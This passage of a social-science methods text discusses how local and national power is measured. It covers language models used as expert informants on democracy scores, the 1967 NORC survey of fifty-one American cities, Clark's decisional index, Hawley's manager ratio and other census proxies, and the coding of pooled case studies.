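Experts disagree most about the places where information is hardest to get. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, calculated the standard deviation of the experts' ratings for each country. It averaged about 0.25 points for Denmark and Switzerland and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, on scales that often run from 0 to 4. Critics of V-Dem have also argued that experts may share the same error, because general pessimism among them could make democracy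 appear to be declining worldwide.

Weidmann and colleagues then gave the same questions to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, covering 54 indicators in 171 countries for 2023. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the V-Dem scores at 0.64 on average, and Llama's at 0.50. But on average, GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 points lower than the experts did, and Llama rated them 0.5 points higher. Llama's ratings were too high in 97 per cent of countries. Both models' ratings were close to the experts' where the experts agreed, and differed more where the experts disagreed more.

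Averaging the two models reduced the difference to about 0.1 points because their errors, −0.28 and +0.5, had opposite signs. The errors of two pessimistic models would not have cancelled out. Weidmann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each model's bias before combining them, which requires human ratings for comparison.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven published studies with three of them. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, Qwen3.8-27B is a model researchers can run on their own computers, and JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The table shows their agreement with human coders on some of the tasks.

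| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy scores, from the country's name (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Parties' left–right positions, from their names (correlation) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Economic positions of British manifestos, from the text (correlation) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Whether a 2021 tweet concerns content moderation (accuracy) | 89% | 91% | 88% |
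| Type of terrorist attack, from a summary (accuracy) | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| Cost of 1,000 democracy scores | 2.0 cents | 1.2 cents | 5.8 cents |

At Luna's price, all 9,063 democracy scores cost about 11 cents. Language models are therefore cheap enough to use as informants, but their accuracy is still a problem. The V-Dem scores for 2023 were public before developers trained the three newer models, so some of the agreement may be due to memorized scores. All the models also did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. This is a serious weakness for a study of local power, because a model's answers might reflect a city's old reputation long after its leaders have changed.

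Unlike asking eleven people, asking the same model eleven times removes only random variation in the answers and leaves the model's bias untouched. Different models may also share errors. In a task that ranked survey answers by economic knowledge, Luna's and Qwen's scales both correlated at about 0.94 with GPT-4o's. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared the models with human judges because agreement among models proves little.

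If a model's stated confidence is realistic, researchers can use it to decide which answers a person should check. It is much less useful for this when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. When the models compared pairs of parties, 74 per cent of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18 per cent of JEV's and 16 per cent of Qwen's.

Models generally did better with a text to read than with only a name, which suggests using them on council minutes and newspaper reports. Even with texts, the results depend on the task. Given only the category names, Qwen found 6 of 53 news articles about conflict. A researcher using a model to record who opposed each measure in fifty cities should therefore have people code a sample from every city first, since the model's error rate on one city's well-kept minutes may not hold for another's.

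## The survey of fifty-one American cities

In 1967, interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) put the same questions to people in the same kinds of post in fifty-one American cities. They asked who had taken part in particular local decisions and whose views had prevailed. Terry Clark, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used the answers to measure how centralised decision-making was in each city. He then examined whether centralised cities spent more or less public money than cities where many actors took part.

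Few researchers had studied the consequences of power by measuring what cities did. Aiken and Alford (1968), in *Community Structure and Mobilization*, complained that both elitists and pluralists assumed that people with power get things done. Hunter could not have settled the matter by studying Atlanta alone, because finding out whether centralised cities build more housing requires comparing them with cities that are not centralised.

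### Choosing the cities

NORC took the fifty-one cities from its Permanent Community Sample, a probability sample of 200 American cities with 50,000 or more people. Every eligible city had a known chance of selection, so researchers could not pick cities that suited their theory or were nearby. Because the sample is permanent, each new study of these cities can use data from earlier ones.

The fifty-one cities had between 50,000 and 750,000 people and were in 22 states, according to the survey's archive record, *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark, 2008). The upper limit excluded New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. The survey included Atlanta but not New Haven, so it could not directly settle the argument between Hunter and Dahl.

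Cities can have known but unequal chances of selection, which affects what an average means. Suppose a country has 90 cities of 60,000 people, each with a centralisation score of 8, and ten cities of 540,000, each with a score of 4. The average across cities is 7.6, but half of all residents live in the ten large cities, so the average across residents is 6. The fifty-one cities include many large ones for so short a list, among them Boston, Buffalo, Milwaukee, Pittsburgh, St. Louis, San Francisco and Seattle. Describing American cities in general from these data requires knowing each city's chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly.

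The cities are also not fully independent of each other. Some are close together, such as Minneapolis and St. Paul, or Cambridge and Malden near Boston, and may share newspapers and employers. At least eight are in California, and cities in one state have the same laws on taxes and municipal duties, so a peculiarity of Californian law could affect all of their results.

### Eight informants or twelve

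Accounts of the survey differ on how many people NORC interviewed in each city. Clark's archive record gives eight but lists only seven posts: the mayor, the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties, the president of the largest bank, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, a labour leader, and a leading newspaper editor or publisher. *Policy Responsiveness and Fiscal Strain in 51 American Communities* (Schumaker, Getter and Clark 1984), a later manual for users of the data, gives twelve. Both figures could be right if the interviewers asked eight people the general questions and four specialists about single subjects, but that is only a guess.

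The total was therefore 408 interviews on one account and 612 on the other. At one working day per interview, that is 1.6 to 2.4 weeks per city, compared with 48 weeks for the interviews in Lawrence.

The uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the results. If a single informant's answers have a reliability of 0.3 and informants' errors are unrelated, the combined answers of eight informants have a reliability of 0.77, and those of twelve have a reliability of 0.84. A true correlation of 0.40 between centralisation and a perfectly measured outcome would then appear as 0.35 with eight informants and 0.37 with twelve.

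The choice of informants is a bigger concern than their number. None of the seven posts is in a neighbourhood association or a civil rights group, although the interviews covered race relations. If bankers, editors and party chairmen all overlooked a tenants' organisation, interviewing twelve of them instead of eight would not have revealed it.

### The ersatz decisional method

Clark called his approach the "ersatz decisional method". It follows the logic of Dahl's work in New Haven but replaces months of observation and reading with informants' accounts of what happened. The procedure has four steps:

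1. **Choose the same issues in every city.** Clark used urban renewal, the election of the mayor, air pollution and the anti-poverty programme. NORC's interviews also covered race relations, health, education and economic development.
2. **Ask each informant the same questions about each issue.** The interviewer asks who started the action, who supported it, who opposed it and whose views prevailed.
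3. **Combine the informants' answers.** For each issue, this produces a list of the people and organisations that took part.
4. **Compare the lists across issues.** A city is more centralised if few actors took part in each issue and if the same actors kept reappearing.

Asking about the same issues everywhere prevents one city's informants from talking about schools while another's talk about roads.

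The fourth step needs a formula that takes account of both the number of actors and the overlap between issues. The one below is a simplified illustration, not Clark's own scoring rule:

dispersal = number of different actors / number of issues

This is the same as

dispersal = average number of actors per issue / average number of issues per actor

The score rises when more actors take part in each issue and falls when the same actors take part in several. Here are two invented cities:

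| Issue | Millport | Lakeside |
|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | Mayor, bank, Chamber of Commerce | Mayor, renewal agency, builders' association |
| Mayoral election | Mayor, bank, newspaper | Mayor, Democratic Party, labour council |
| Air pollution | Mayor, bank, Chamber of Commerce | Health department, steel company, doctors' society |
| Anti-poverty programme | Mayor, bank, Chamber of Commerce | Mayor, school board, council of churches |
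| **Different actors** | **4** | **10** |
| **Dispersal** | **4 / 4 = 1.0** | **10 / 4 = 2.5** |

Both cities have three actors per issue, so a researcher who counted only the participants in each issue would see no difference. But the average actor takes part in three issues in Millport (12 appearances by four actors) and 1.2 in Lakeside (12 appearances by ten actors). Dividing the three actors per issue by these averages again gives 1.0 for Millport and 2.5 for Lakeside.

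With only four issues, a few coding decisions can change the score. If air pollution had never come up in Lakeside, the city would have seven different actors. Dividing by the three remaining issues gives 2.3, while dividing by all four gives 1.75. Dividing by three treats the missing issue as if it held no information about power. Dividing by four makes the city look more centralised, which would be correct if the steel company had kept people from raising the issue, but not if the air was clean.

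The formula also counts participation regardless of who won, and an active organisation may seldom win, as the East Lawrence Improvement Association's record showed. If Lakeside's mayor got his way on renewal, the election and the anti-poverty programme, he won on three issues, while each of the other nine actors took part in only one. A researcher can use the question about whose views prevailed to calculate a separate score for winners.

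NORC's data files keep the individual answers as well as the combined scores for each city, so other researchers can try a different formula, leave out an issue, or check whether the party chairmen named the same participants as the bankers did.

### Reform government and centralised decisions

Clark published his main results in *Community Structure, Decision-Making, Budget Expenditures, and Urban Renewal in 51 American Communities* (1968). Decision-making tended to be more dispersed in larger cities and in those with more varied economies. It was more centralised in cities with reform government, a correlation that Aiken and Alford describe as high. American reformers had promoted this form of government as an alternative to party machines. It has a professional manager, ballots without party labels, and council members elected by the whole city instead of by separate wards.

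A council member with a safe ward, or a party with its own voters, can hold out against the mayor and the Chamber of Commerce, so removing wards and parties removes some of the independent actors.

But part of the correlation could come from the measure itself. One of the four issues is a mayoral election, and informants in a city without party labels have fewer organisations to name. In Lakeside, deleting the Democratic Party from the list lowers the dispersal score from 2.5 to 2.25, even if the same people keep running the same campaigns. In some cities with a manager, the council chooses the mayor from its own members, so informants may have little to describe. A researcher could check this by recalculating the index without the mayoral election. If reform cities still looked more centralised on the other three issues, the finding would be much more convincing.

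### Dispersed power and public spending

Clark had expected dispersed decision-making to lower a city's outputs, meaning what its government produces or spends. He reasoned that when many separate groups have a say, they coordinate little, and proposals should fail unless the city has "integrative mechanisms" to bring the groups together. Instead, cities with more dispersed decision-making had larger budgets and spent more on urban renewal.

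Clark could have saved the hypothesis by arguing that the dispersed cities had good integrative mechanisms. He had suggested that reform institutions might serve as such mechanisms, since a city manager can coordinate groups that would otherwise get in each other's way. Aiken and Alford argued that if reform institutions lead to centralised decisions, they cannot also compensate for decentralisation.

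That objection goes too far. A vaccine can make a disease rarer and also make the remaining cases milder, and a city manager could likewise make dispersed power less common while helping the cities where power is still dispersed. But testing this idea requires cities with both reform government and dispersed power, and the high correlation means there are few of them. If 26 of the fifty-one cities had reform governments and 20 of those were centralised, the argument would depend on six cities.

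By 1972 Clark had a different explanation, which he stated in the title of a research paper, *Centralization Encourages Public Goods, but Decentralization Generates Separable Goods*. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in the city, while a separable good, such as a new playground or a building contract, goes to a particular group.

Bargaining over separable goods can raise spending. Suppose a city has ten groups of equal size, and each wants a project that costs $1 million and is worth $700,000 to that group alone. All ten groups share the cost equally through taxes, so each pays $100,000 for each approved project. If one group controls the council, it approves only its own project and the city spends $1 million. If no group has a majority, six of them can agree to vote for each other's projects. Each of the six then pays $600,000 in taxes for a project worth $700,000, so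 all six benefit, and the city spends $6 million.

Groups cannot trade clean air in this way, because nobody can reserve it for those who voted for it. A single dominant group may therefore find it easier to provide clean air if it wants to, though a dominant steel company probably does not.

The example also shows why higher spending does not mean better government. The six projects cost $6 million but are worth $4.2 million, and the four groups outside the bargain each pay $600,000 and get nothing in return.

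Aiken and Alford offered another explanation of why cities with dispersed power might get more done. They argued that a city acts more easily when it has many "centres of power", such as companies, unions and neighbourhood coalitions, and many "interfaces" between them. Interfaces are established relations in which these centres have exchanged resources. For example, an organisation that has dealt with the hospital board before knows what the board wants and what it will offer in return.

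They compared two imaginary communities with ten centres of power each, which makes 45 possible pairs. One has 35 interfaces and the other has 15. If an issue involves four centres chosen at random, an average of about 4.7 of their six pairs will already have a relationship in the first community, but only two will in the second. The first would therefore reach agreement sooner.

Their second comparison is less convincing. Both communities have 20 interfaces, but one has ten centres of power and the other has 25. Aiken and Alford expected the one with 25 to be more successful because its organisers can recruit more allies from outside the immediate dispute. But 25 centres make 300 possible pairs, so in an issue involving four centres, on average only 0.4 of the six pairs among them would have dealt with each other before, against 2.7 in the smaller system. By the reasoning of the first example,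 the community with 25 centres should find it harder to act, even though it may have more potential allies.

Aiken and Alford applied their theory to money that cities obtained from federal anti-poverty programmes, and warned that issues requiring a city to redistribute its own resources may work differently. Much of the money for urban renewal also came from the federal government. Cities where power is dispersed may well be good at applying for outside funds, which create few local losers, but no better than others at raising taxes.

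### Other reasons for the link with spending

Urban renewal was both one of the issues in Clark's index and one of the outcomes he wanted to explain. A large renewal programme creates participants because it needs an agency, attracts builders, and gives residents who face eviction a reason to organise. Informants in a city with a large programme will have more actors to name, so the city will get a higher dispersal score even if the programme came first.

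Leaving urban renewal out of the index would remove this direct link. In the invented cities, Millport would then have four actors over three issues, or 1.3, and Lakeside would have eight over three, or 2.7. Their ranking would stay the same, and it would be useful to check whether the ranking of the real cities would too.

The problem with total spending is that American city governments have different responsibilities. Some run the schools or pay for welfare, and others leave these to a school district or a county. If one city spends $300 per resident, including $140 on schools, and another with a separate school district spends $180, the first appears to spend two-thirds more. Without schools, the first spends $160, which is less than the second.

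If older, larger cities tend to have both more responsibilities and more dispersed power, a regression on total spending could show a link between power and spending that has nothing to do with how cities make decisions. The survey's data files list education, health, culture and welfare spending separately, so some correction is possible. Clark, Lorna Ferguson and Robert Shapiro later developed functional performance analysis (1982) to make municipal spending more comparable.

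Evidence from other cities supports the direction of Clark's result. Aiken classified the power structures of 31 communities from published studies and found that those with more dispersed power had obtained more federal money for anti-poverty programmes, urban renewal and low-rent housing. Aiken and Alford report correlations from 0.16 to 0.43. In a sample of 31, a simple correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the weaker results could easily be due to chance. The results are also limited to federal money.

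### How much fifty-one cities can reveal

Although fifty-one cities is a large sample for a study of community power, it is small for a regression. A simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and more when the researcher holds other traits constant. If the true correlation between dispersal and spending were 0.30, a study of fifty-one cities would have only a 57 per cent chance of detecting it. An observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong.

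With all 200 cities in the Permanent Community Sample, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 would have risen to about 99 per cent, but the study would have required 1,600 interviews at eight per city, or 2,400 at twelve. When a study aims to explain differences between cities, money is usually better spent on more cities than on more informants in each. In the earlier example, raising the number of informants from eight to twelve increases the observed correlation only from 0.35 to 0.37.

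The small number of issues causes errors that adding cities or informants cannot remove. Someone who dominates school politics but ignores renewal, elections, smoke and poverty will not appear in the index. The anti-poverty programme was also an unusual issue. The federal law that created it in 1964 called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the people it served, so some of the participation that informants reported may have resulted from federal rules rather than from how the city normally made decisions. A user of the survey could calculate the index four times, leaving out a different issue each time, and see which cities change rank.

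The survey is also limited because all the interviews took place in one year. Newark, one of the fifty-one cities, had a major riot in July 1967, and informants there could have described the anti-poverty programme quite differently in June and in August. Because the survey measured decision-making only once, it also cannot show whether a city's spending rose after power became more dispersed, or whether new spending brought new groups into politics.

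### Later studies of the same cities

Researchers kept adding to the data for years. Schumaker and colleagues describe several questionnaires mailed to policymakers, administrators and informants in the sample's cities, and new figures from federal agencies and organisations concerned with municipal affairs. Bova and Worley (1991), in *NORC Bibliography of Publications 1941-1991*, list dozens of publications from Clark's project. The project's series of research reports had reached number 132 by 1983.

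Mail questionnaires are much cheaper than interviews, but their results are harder to compare with those of earlier interviews. If informants named ten actors to an interviewer in 1967 and six on a form some years later, power may have become more concentrated, or people may name fewer actors on a form than in person. The best safeguard is to use both methods in a few cities in the same year and measure the difference.

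Much of the later work was about city finances. After New York's fiscal crisis of 1975, Clark and three colleagues asked in *How Many New Yorks?* (1976) how other cities compared. New York was far too large for the 1967 survey, but a sample of ordinary cities was useful for judging how unusual its troubles were. Clark and Ferguson's *City Money* (1983) dealt with fiscal strain and cutbacks. Michael Grimes and colleagues used the cities to study different dimensions of leadership, and Clark eventually extended his comparisons to other countries.

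Cities with more Catholic residents also tended to spend more, and in *The Irish Ethic and the Spirit of Patronage* (1975) Clark looked for the reason in Irish Americans' approach to politics. If the high-spending cities had both many Catholic residents and dispersed power, fifty-one cases would be too few to separate the two influences on spending with much confidence.

Matthew Crenson used the survey very differently in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), to find out why some cities with dirty air had argued about it while others had not. He compared pollution levels with what informants reported about local politics, the kind of comparison McFarland had suggested for finding issues that never come up. One of his main examples was Gary, Indiana, a steel town with extraordinarily bad air after the Second World War, where residents did not demand action until much later. Crenson argued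 that industry's reputation for power helped keep the subject off the agenda, even when companies did nothing visible to suppress it.

His design addresses one of Wolfinger's complaints about nondecisions because it lets a researcher observe that an issue is missing. It does not fully explain why nobody raised the issue. People in Gary may have feared the steel company, but they may also have accepted the smoke in exchange for well-paid work. A researcher could distinguish these explanations much better by asking residents whether they wanted cleaner air, and what they thought would happen if they asked for it, than by interviewing a mayor and a bank president.

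In *Community Power and Population Increase* (1981), Larry Lyon and colleagues asked whether powerful business leaders make a city grow. They were testing the "growth machine" model, in which landowners, developers and their allies dominate local politics because a larger population makes their property more valuable. Domhoff describes these groups as seeking to maximise rents from land and buildings, often against opposition from neighbourhoods and environmentalists. To test the model, Lyon and colleagues examined how business influence was related to population growth.

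Growth creates rich developers, so a survey taken after a boom could find influential businesses even if they did nothing to cause the boom. Measuring influence in 1967 and growth in the following years partly avoids this problem, but not for a city that had already been growing for decades. Phoenix and San Jose, both in the sample, had been expanding rapidly for reasons that included climate and new industries.

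Annexation also complicates the measurement of growth. A city of 200,000 that annexes a suburb of 20,000 grows by 10 per cent without anyone moving house. Some cities in Texas could annex land fairly easily, while other municipalities surrounded Boston. A fair test would measure growth within fixed boundaries, or count annexation separately as something that business leaders might have promoted.

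Humphrey and Krannich's Pennsylvania study had found no significant effect of efforts to attract industry and commerce. This does not directly contradict the growth machine model, because business influence is different from official promotion. A developer with enough influence to get land rezoned may not need a promotional campaign.

In a later survey of leaders in nearly 300 suburbs, *Political Regimes and Suburban Growth, 1980-1990*, Logan and Crowder (2002) found that pro-growth coalitions were by far the most common kind of local regime, although they were less likely to dominate in higher-status communities. If nearly every place has such a coalition, there is also little variation to compare, so a study could find no effect of the coalitions on growth even if all of them were effective.

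Another NORC project, on northern cities, came closer than Clark's survey to combining several methods with many cases. Robert Crain, Laura Morlock and James Vanecko drew on it for a 1969 conference paper about the influence of reputational, positional and decisional elites. Clark measured centralisation with one method in all fifty-one cities, so he could not detect a bias that varied with city size. He could have checked for one by reconstructing the same four issues from council records and newspapers in as few as six of the cities, three large and three small.

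## Using census figures and policy results in place of direct measures

The survey of fifty-one cities took at least 408 interviews. Aiken and Alford compared 676 cities without interviewing anyone, using figures from the census, municipal yearbooks and a federal list of anti-poverty grants. These figures are proxies, meaning figures published for another purpose that a researcher uses in place of a direct measure of power. With proxies, researchers can study every American city above a certain size at almost no cost. They can also detect small relationships, since in 676 cities a correlation of only 0.08 is statistically significant. But a large sample does not help if the proxy measures something other than power.

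### Hawley's ratio

In 1963 the sociologist Amos Hawley proposed a proxy for how concentrated power is in a city:

MPO ratio = managers, proprietors and officials / employed labour force

In *Structural Correlates of Community Innovation*, Hartling (1974) explains why the ratio of managers to city size can indicate how concentrated power is. Hawley regarded power as the whole community's ability to mobilise people and resources for a collective purpose. This ability lies in the community's firms, public agencies and other units, and managers exercise it. If a city has few managers for its size, few people need to agree before it can act. Its power should therefore be concentrated, which should make it more successful in collective projects.

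Here is the ratio for two invented cities. In Forgeton, one steelworks employs half the workers. Seaview is a resort with many retired residents and no large employer.

| | Forgeton | Seaview |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Employed labour force | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Managers, proprietors and officials | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Share of the labour force** | **7.5%** | **10%** |
| Share of all residents | 3% | 3% |

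By Hawley's reasoning, power is more concentrated in Forgeton. The last row matters because Aiken and Alford describe Hawley's denominator as the total population, while Hartling describes it as the labour force. If the denominator is the total population, the two cities no longer differ.

Hawley tested the idea on urban renewal, the federally funded clearance and rebuilding of run-down districts. He ranked cities as most successful if they had completed a programme or were still carrying one out, less successful if they had entered one and withdrawn, and least successful if they had never entered one. Cities with lower ratios were more successful, as he had predicted.

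### Other explanations for the renewal result

Forgeton's ratio is low because a large plant needs fewer managers per worker than small shops do. But a steelworks may also bring a strong union and much old housing. Aiken and Alford point out that Hawley's low-ratio cities tended to be older manufacturing cities, often in the Northeast, with large plants, less-educated residents and an elected mayor instead of a city manager. They thought such cities probably had many independent organisations that could act in politics. If so, a low ratio would indicate dispersed power.

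Bruce Straits reanalysed Hawley's data in 1965 and raised the problem that some cities need renewal more than others. According to Hartling, Straits found moderate correlations between the ratio and the age and condition of a city's housing. Cities with few managers may have carried out more renewal simply because more of their buildings were in poor condition.

Straits also noted that the ratio leaves out managers who work in a city but live outside it. If 1,000 of Forgeton's managers moved to a suburb and kept their jobs, the ratio would fall from 7.5 to 5.1 per cent (2,000 / 39,000), although the same people would still be running the same firms.

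Education is another possible explanation for Hawley's result. Robert Crain and Donald Rosenthal studied 308 cities with some involvement in urban renewal, and found that renewal was less successful where more adults had four years of college. They argued that educated residents organise opposition more easily, which makes officials reluctant to act. This could produce Hawley's result even if power was equally concentrated across the cities. Aiken and Alford objected that Crain and Rosenthal had no data on whether educated residents took part more, and that turnout in local elections was lower in better-educated cities.

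### Checking the ratio against studies of actual cities

Michael Aiken's 31 communities offer a more direct check. As *Community Power and Community Mobilization* describes, he built a scale of how widely power was spread from a content analysis of studies of local decision-making. He sorted the communities into four types:

- **Pyramidal:** one group leads on most matters.
- **Factional:** lasting groups compete for control.
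- **Coalitional:** alliances change from issue to issue.
- **Amorphous:** no stable pattern of leadership appears.

Communities with more dispersed power participated more in four federal programmes, namely public housing, urban renewal, the war on poverty and Model Cities. This conflicts with Hawley's interpretation, since urban renewal was the programme he had studied.

Aiken's scale is closer to a direct measure of power than a census ratio is, but it carries over any faults in the original studies. If Walton was right about the influence of method, some communities may count as pyramidal because of who studied them. The order of the types is also debatable, because an amorphous community may have widely spread power or very little organised power at all. A second reader could classify the same studies independently to check how reliable the coding is, but that would not correct errors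 in the studies.

The best test of Hawley's ratio came ten years after he proposed it. *The Ecological Approach in Measuring Community Power Concentration* (Williams, 1973) calculated the ratio for three groups of communities that researchers had already studied by the reputational or decisional method. The ratios were higher where power was concentrated, the opposite of what Hawley had assumed. Random errors in the earlier studies would weaken a true relationship but would not normally reverse it, so the result is strong evidence against Hawley's interpretation.

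Reversing the ratio's meaning does not make it useful either. Williams found that it accounted for only a small part of the variation in how concentrated power was, and concluded that it was not a valid indicator. If it accounted for 9 per cent, to take a hypothetical figure, the correlation would be 0.3. Assuming both measures were normally distributed, someone who used the ratio to decide which of two cities was more centralised would then be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

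### A city's age and size as proxies

Aiken and Alford needed proxies for the centres of power and interfaces in their theory. They used population for the number of centres, because a large city has more kinds of organisation. For the interfaces they used the city's age, measured by the census year in which it reached 10,000 people, because organisations in an old city have had longer to deal with each other.

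*Community structure and innovation* (1970) reports the urban renewal results from tests of these proxies on three programmes. A positive correlation in the table means that older or larger cities did more.

| Programme | Cities | Result measured | Correlation with age | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | 581 | Whether and how soon a city entered; federal money reserved per resident | Older cities did more | Larger cities did more |
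| Public housing | 637 | How early a city first applied under the 1949 Housing Act | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| War on poverty | 676 | Federal money per resident by June 1966 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

A city's age predicted how much poverty money it received better than its size did. Older cities tend to be larger, but the correlation between age and poverty money fell only to 0.35 when size was held constant, while the correlation for size fell to 0.16 when age was held constant. Regional differences do not explain the result, because older cities received more poverty money within each of the four regions Aiken and Alford compared.

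They then examined other traits that might explain the results. The figures below are the percentages of variation between cities that each group of traits accounts for on its own.

| Traits | War on poverty | Public housing |
|---|---|---|
| Age and size | 25% | 21% |
| Need, such as low incomes and unemployment | 19% | 31% |
| Ethnic, racial and religious diversity | 16% | 24% |
| City employees per 1,000 residents | 11% | 12% |
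| Form of government | 5% | 2% |
| **All together** | **38%** | **41%** |

The separate percentages add up to about twice the combined figure because the traits overlap. Old cities also tend to be large, poor and diverse. After all the other traits were included, age and size added only 4.7 percentage points for poverty money and 3.2 for housing. Aiken and Alford recognised that no calculation could divide the shared part between the traits. These small additions suggest that age and size stand for something the other figures don't measure, but they do not show that it is the number of organisations or the relations between them.

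Form of government worked poorly here as a proxy for centralisation. None of its four indicators had a significant effect in either programme once the other traits were held constant. It had seemed a promising proxy because Clark found more centralised decisions in cities with reform government.

### Need, activists and staff

Aiken and Alford acknowledged an obvious rival explanation, unmeasured need. With six indicators of need held constant, the correlation between a city's age and its poverty money fell only from 0.48 to 0.42. This small drop is evidence against the rival explanation only if the indicators measure need well.

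Suppose that true need correlates at 0.7 with both age and poverty money, and that age has no effect of its own. Age and money would then correlate at 0.49. If half the variation in the measure of need is error, holding that measure constant leaves

(0.49 − 0.245) / (1 − 0.245) = 0.32

A researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of age. About three-quarters of the variation in the measure would have to be error to leave 0.42, as in the real data. Unmeasured need is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

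Some census figures fit more than one explanation. Aiken and Alford counted the percentage of nonwhite residents as a measure of diversity, although in the housing study it correlated at 0.66 with the percentage of low-income families. It was by far the strongest of their three diversity measures, so moving it to the "need" group would make need look considerably more important and diversity much less so.

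In the housing study, Aiken and Alford considered whether a few determined activists might explain why some cities applied early. They replied that activists are part of the process they were trying to explain, because every successful application needs sponsors. That answer works only if a city's organisations produce the activists. If large cities have more activists for some other reason, such as having more universities, activists would create a correlation between size and housing even if the number of organisations made no difference.

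They also considered the role of professional staff who know how to write grant applications. They argued that if such staff were decisive, the same cities would apply for every programme, which did not happen. But a city's housing experts may know little about job training, so specialised staff could still explain much of the pattern.

### Policy results as a measure of capacity

The outcomes in these studies are proxies too. Aiken and Alford treated federal money and housing applications as signs of a city's general capacity to organise collective action. They left out the Job Corps because federal officials had largely organised it. They also recorded how long each city took to set up a housing authority after its state first allowed one, because states had passed the necessary laws at different times, Ohio in 1933 and Minnesota only in 1947.

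The measures of capacity did not agree closely. How quickly a city set up a housing authority correlated at only 0.39 with how much public housing it had built or planned per resident. Outside connections also affect policy results. Aiken and Alford mention that Mayor La Guardia's friendship with President Roosevelt helped bring housing money to New York. Money obtained this way is weak evidence of how the city's organisations dealt with each other.

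Hartling objected that studies of this kind mix up three stages: deciding to apply, getting the money and carrying out the programme. A city that never wanted urban renewal and a city whose application the federal government rejected both count as never having entered the programme, even though residents of the second may have organised a large campaign for it.

Hartling tried to isolate the decision to apply to Model Cities, a broad neighbourhood improvement programme created in 1966, by comparing cities that had applied with cities of similar size that had not. Poverty and diversity were related to applying only in cities with fewer than 50,000 people. In cities of 50,000 to 99,999, almost none of the traits was related to applying. A correlation found across hundreds of cities may therefore hold for only some of them.

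### When a proxy is also a cause or a result

A proxy cannot show that power explains a policy if it could be related to the policy in some other way. Suppose that old industry correlates at −0.6 with Hawley's ratio and at 0.5 with urban renewal, and that power has no effect at all. If nothing else connects them, the ratio and renewal will still correlate at

−0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30

This is the negative relationship that Hawley predicted.

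The proxy may also affect the policy directly. Shopkeepers count as proprietors, and they have good reason to oppose a scheme that would demolish their shops. Renewal may therefore be easier in a city with few shopkeepers, even if power there is widely dispersed.

The policy may also change the proxy. If renewal in Seaview forced 500 shopkeepers to close and retire, the city's ratio would fall from 10 to 8.5 per cent (2,500 / 29,500). A researcher using a later census could then conclude that concentrated power had led to renewal, when in fact renewal had lowered the ratio.

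Before using a proxy, a researcher should make these checks:

1. **Compare it with direct measures in the same cities.** The fifty-one-city survey would be suitable for testing Hawley's ratio against Clark's scores, though it would give only a rough estimate of the correlation.
2. **Repeat the comparison in different kinds of city.** A proxy that works in small manufacturing towns may fail in large cities or suburbs.
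3. **Use figures from before the policy began.** This prevents the policy from changing the proxy, although an older cause could still affect both.
4. **Test a prediction on which the explanations differ.** If Hawley's ratio also predicted which cities added fluoride to their water, old housing would be an unlikely reason, though education could still be one.
5. **Try other reasonable definitions.** If the ranking of cities changes when the researcher leaves out shopkeepers or counts managers by workplace, the result depends on details that have little to do with power.

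A proxy that fails the first check can still help a researcher choose where to do fieldwork. The researcher could pick ten cities with very low MPO ratios and ten with very high ones, which would probably have quite different economies, and then use interviews to establish how power worked in each.

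## What goes with concentrated or dispersed power

Interviewing people in twenty cities is expensive, but by the mid-1960s social scientists had published fieldwork on well over a hundred American communities. John Walton pooled 33 of their studies, covering 55 communities, and Gilbert (1967), in *Some trends in community politics*, used data on 166. Researchers could turn each description of a town into a row of data and look for traits that went with concentrated or dispersed power.

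### Coding a case study

A pooled study of this kind takes five steps:

1. Choose the studies. Walton's pool has more communities than studies because some researchers had compared several places. Gilbert's begins in 1920, more than thirty years before Hunter's book, so the earliest researchers in it could not have followed Hunter or Dahl.
2. Classify each community's power structure. Walton's types were pyramidal, factional, coalitional and amorphous, which Aiken also used in *Community Power and Community Mobilization*.
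3. Record how the original researcher worked.
4. Add facts about the place from the census and other sources.
5. Compare the traits of communities with different power structures.

Gilbert's *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964* (2008), the archive record of the larger pool, shows how much a coder can try to extract. For the third step, Gilbert recorded the researchers' techniques, their model of power, how they gained entry to the community, and how many issues they studied. The file also contains ratings of each study's theoretical rigour and how easily someone could repeat it, along with the researchers' sex, education and motives. For the fourth step, Gilbert added the form of government, the dominant party, growth, incomes, ages and ethnic composition.

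The second step requires the most judgement. Careful coders could disagree even about Atlanta, the field's most famous elitist city, and New Haven, its most famous pluralist one. They could classify Atlanta as pyramidal based on what most of Hunter's interviewees believed, or as coalitional based on the overlapping crowds he described. They could classify New Haven under Mayor Lee as coalitional, or as pyramidal because the same mayor was always at the centre.

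Two people should code the studies separately and measure how often they agree. If they agree on whether a community is pyramidal in 40 of 55 cases, their agreement is 73 per cent. But if each of them calls half the communities pyramidal, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.45.

Random coding errors also hide real differences. Suppose that 70 per cent of small towns and 30 per cent of large cities are pyramidal, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the coder misclassifies a fifth of each type, the figures become

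small towns: 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 62 per cent

large cities: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 38 per cent

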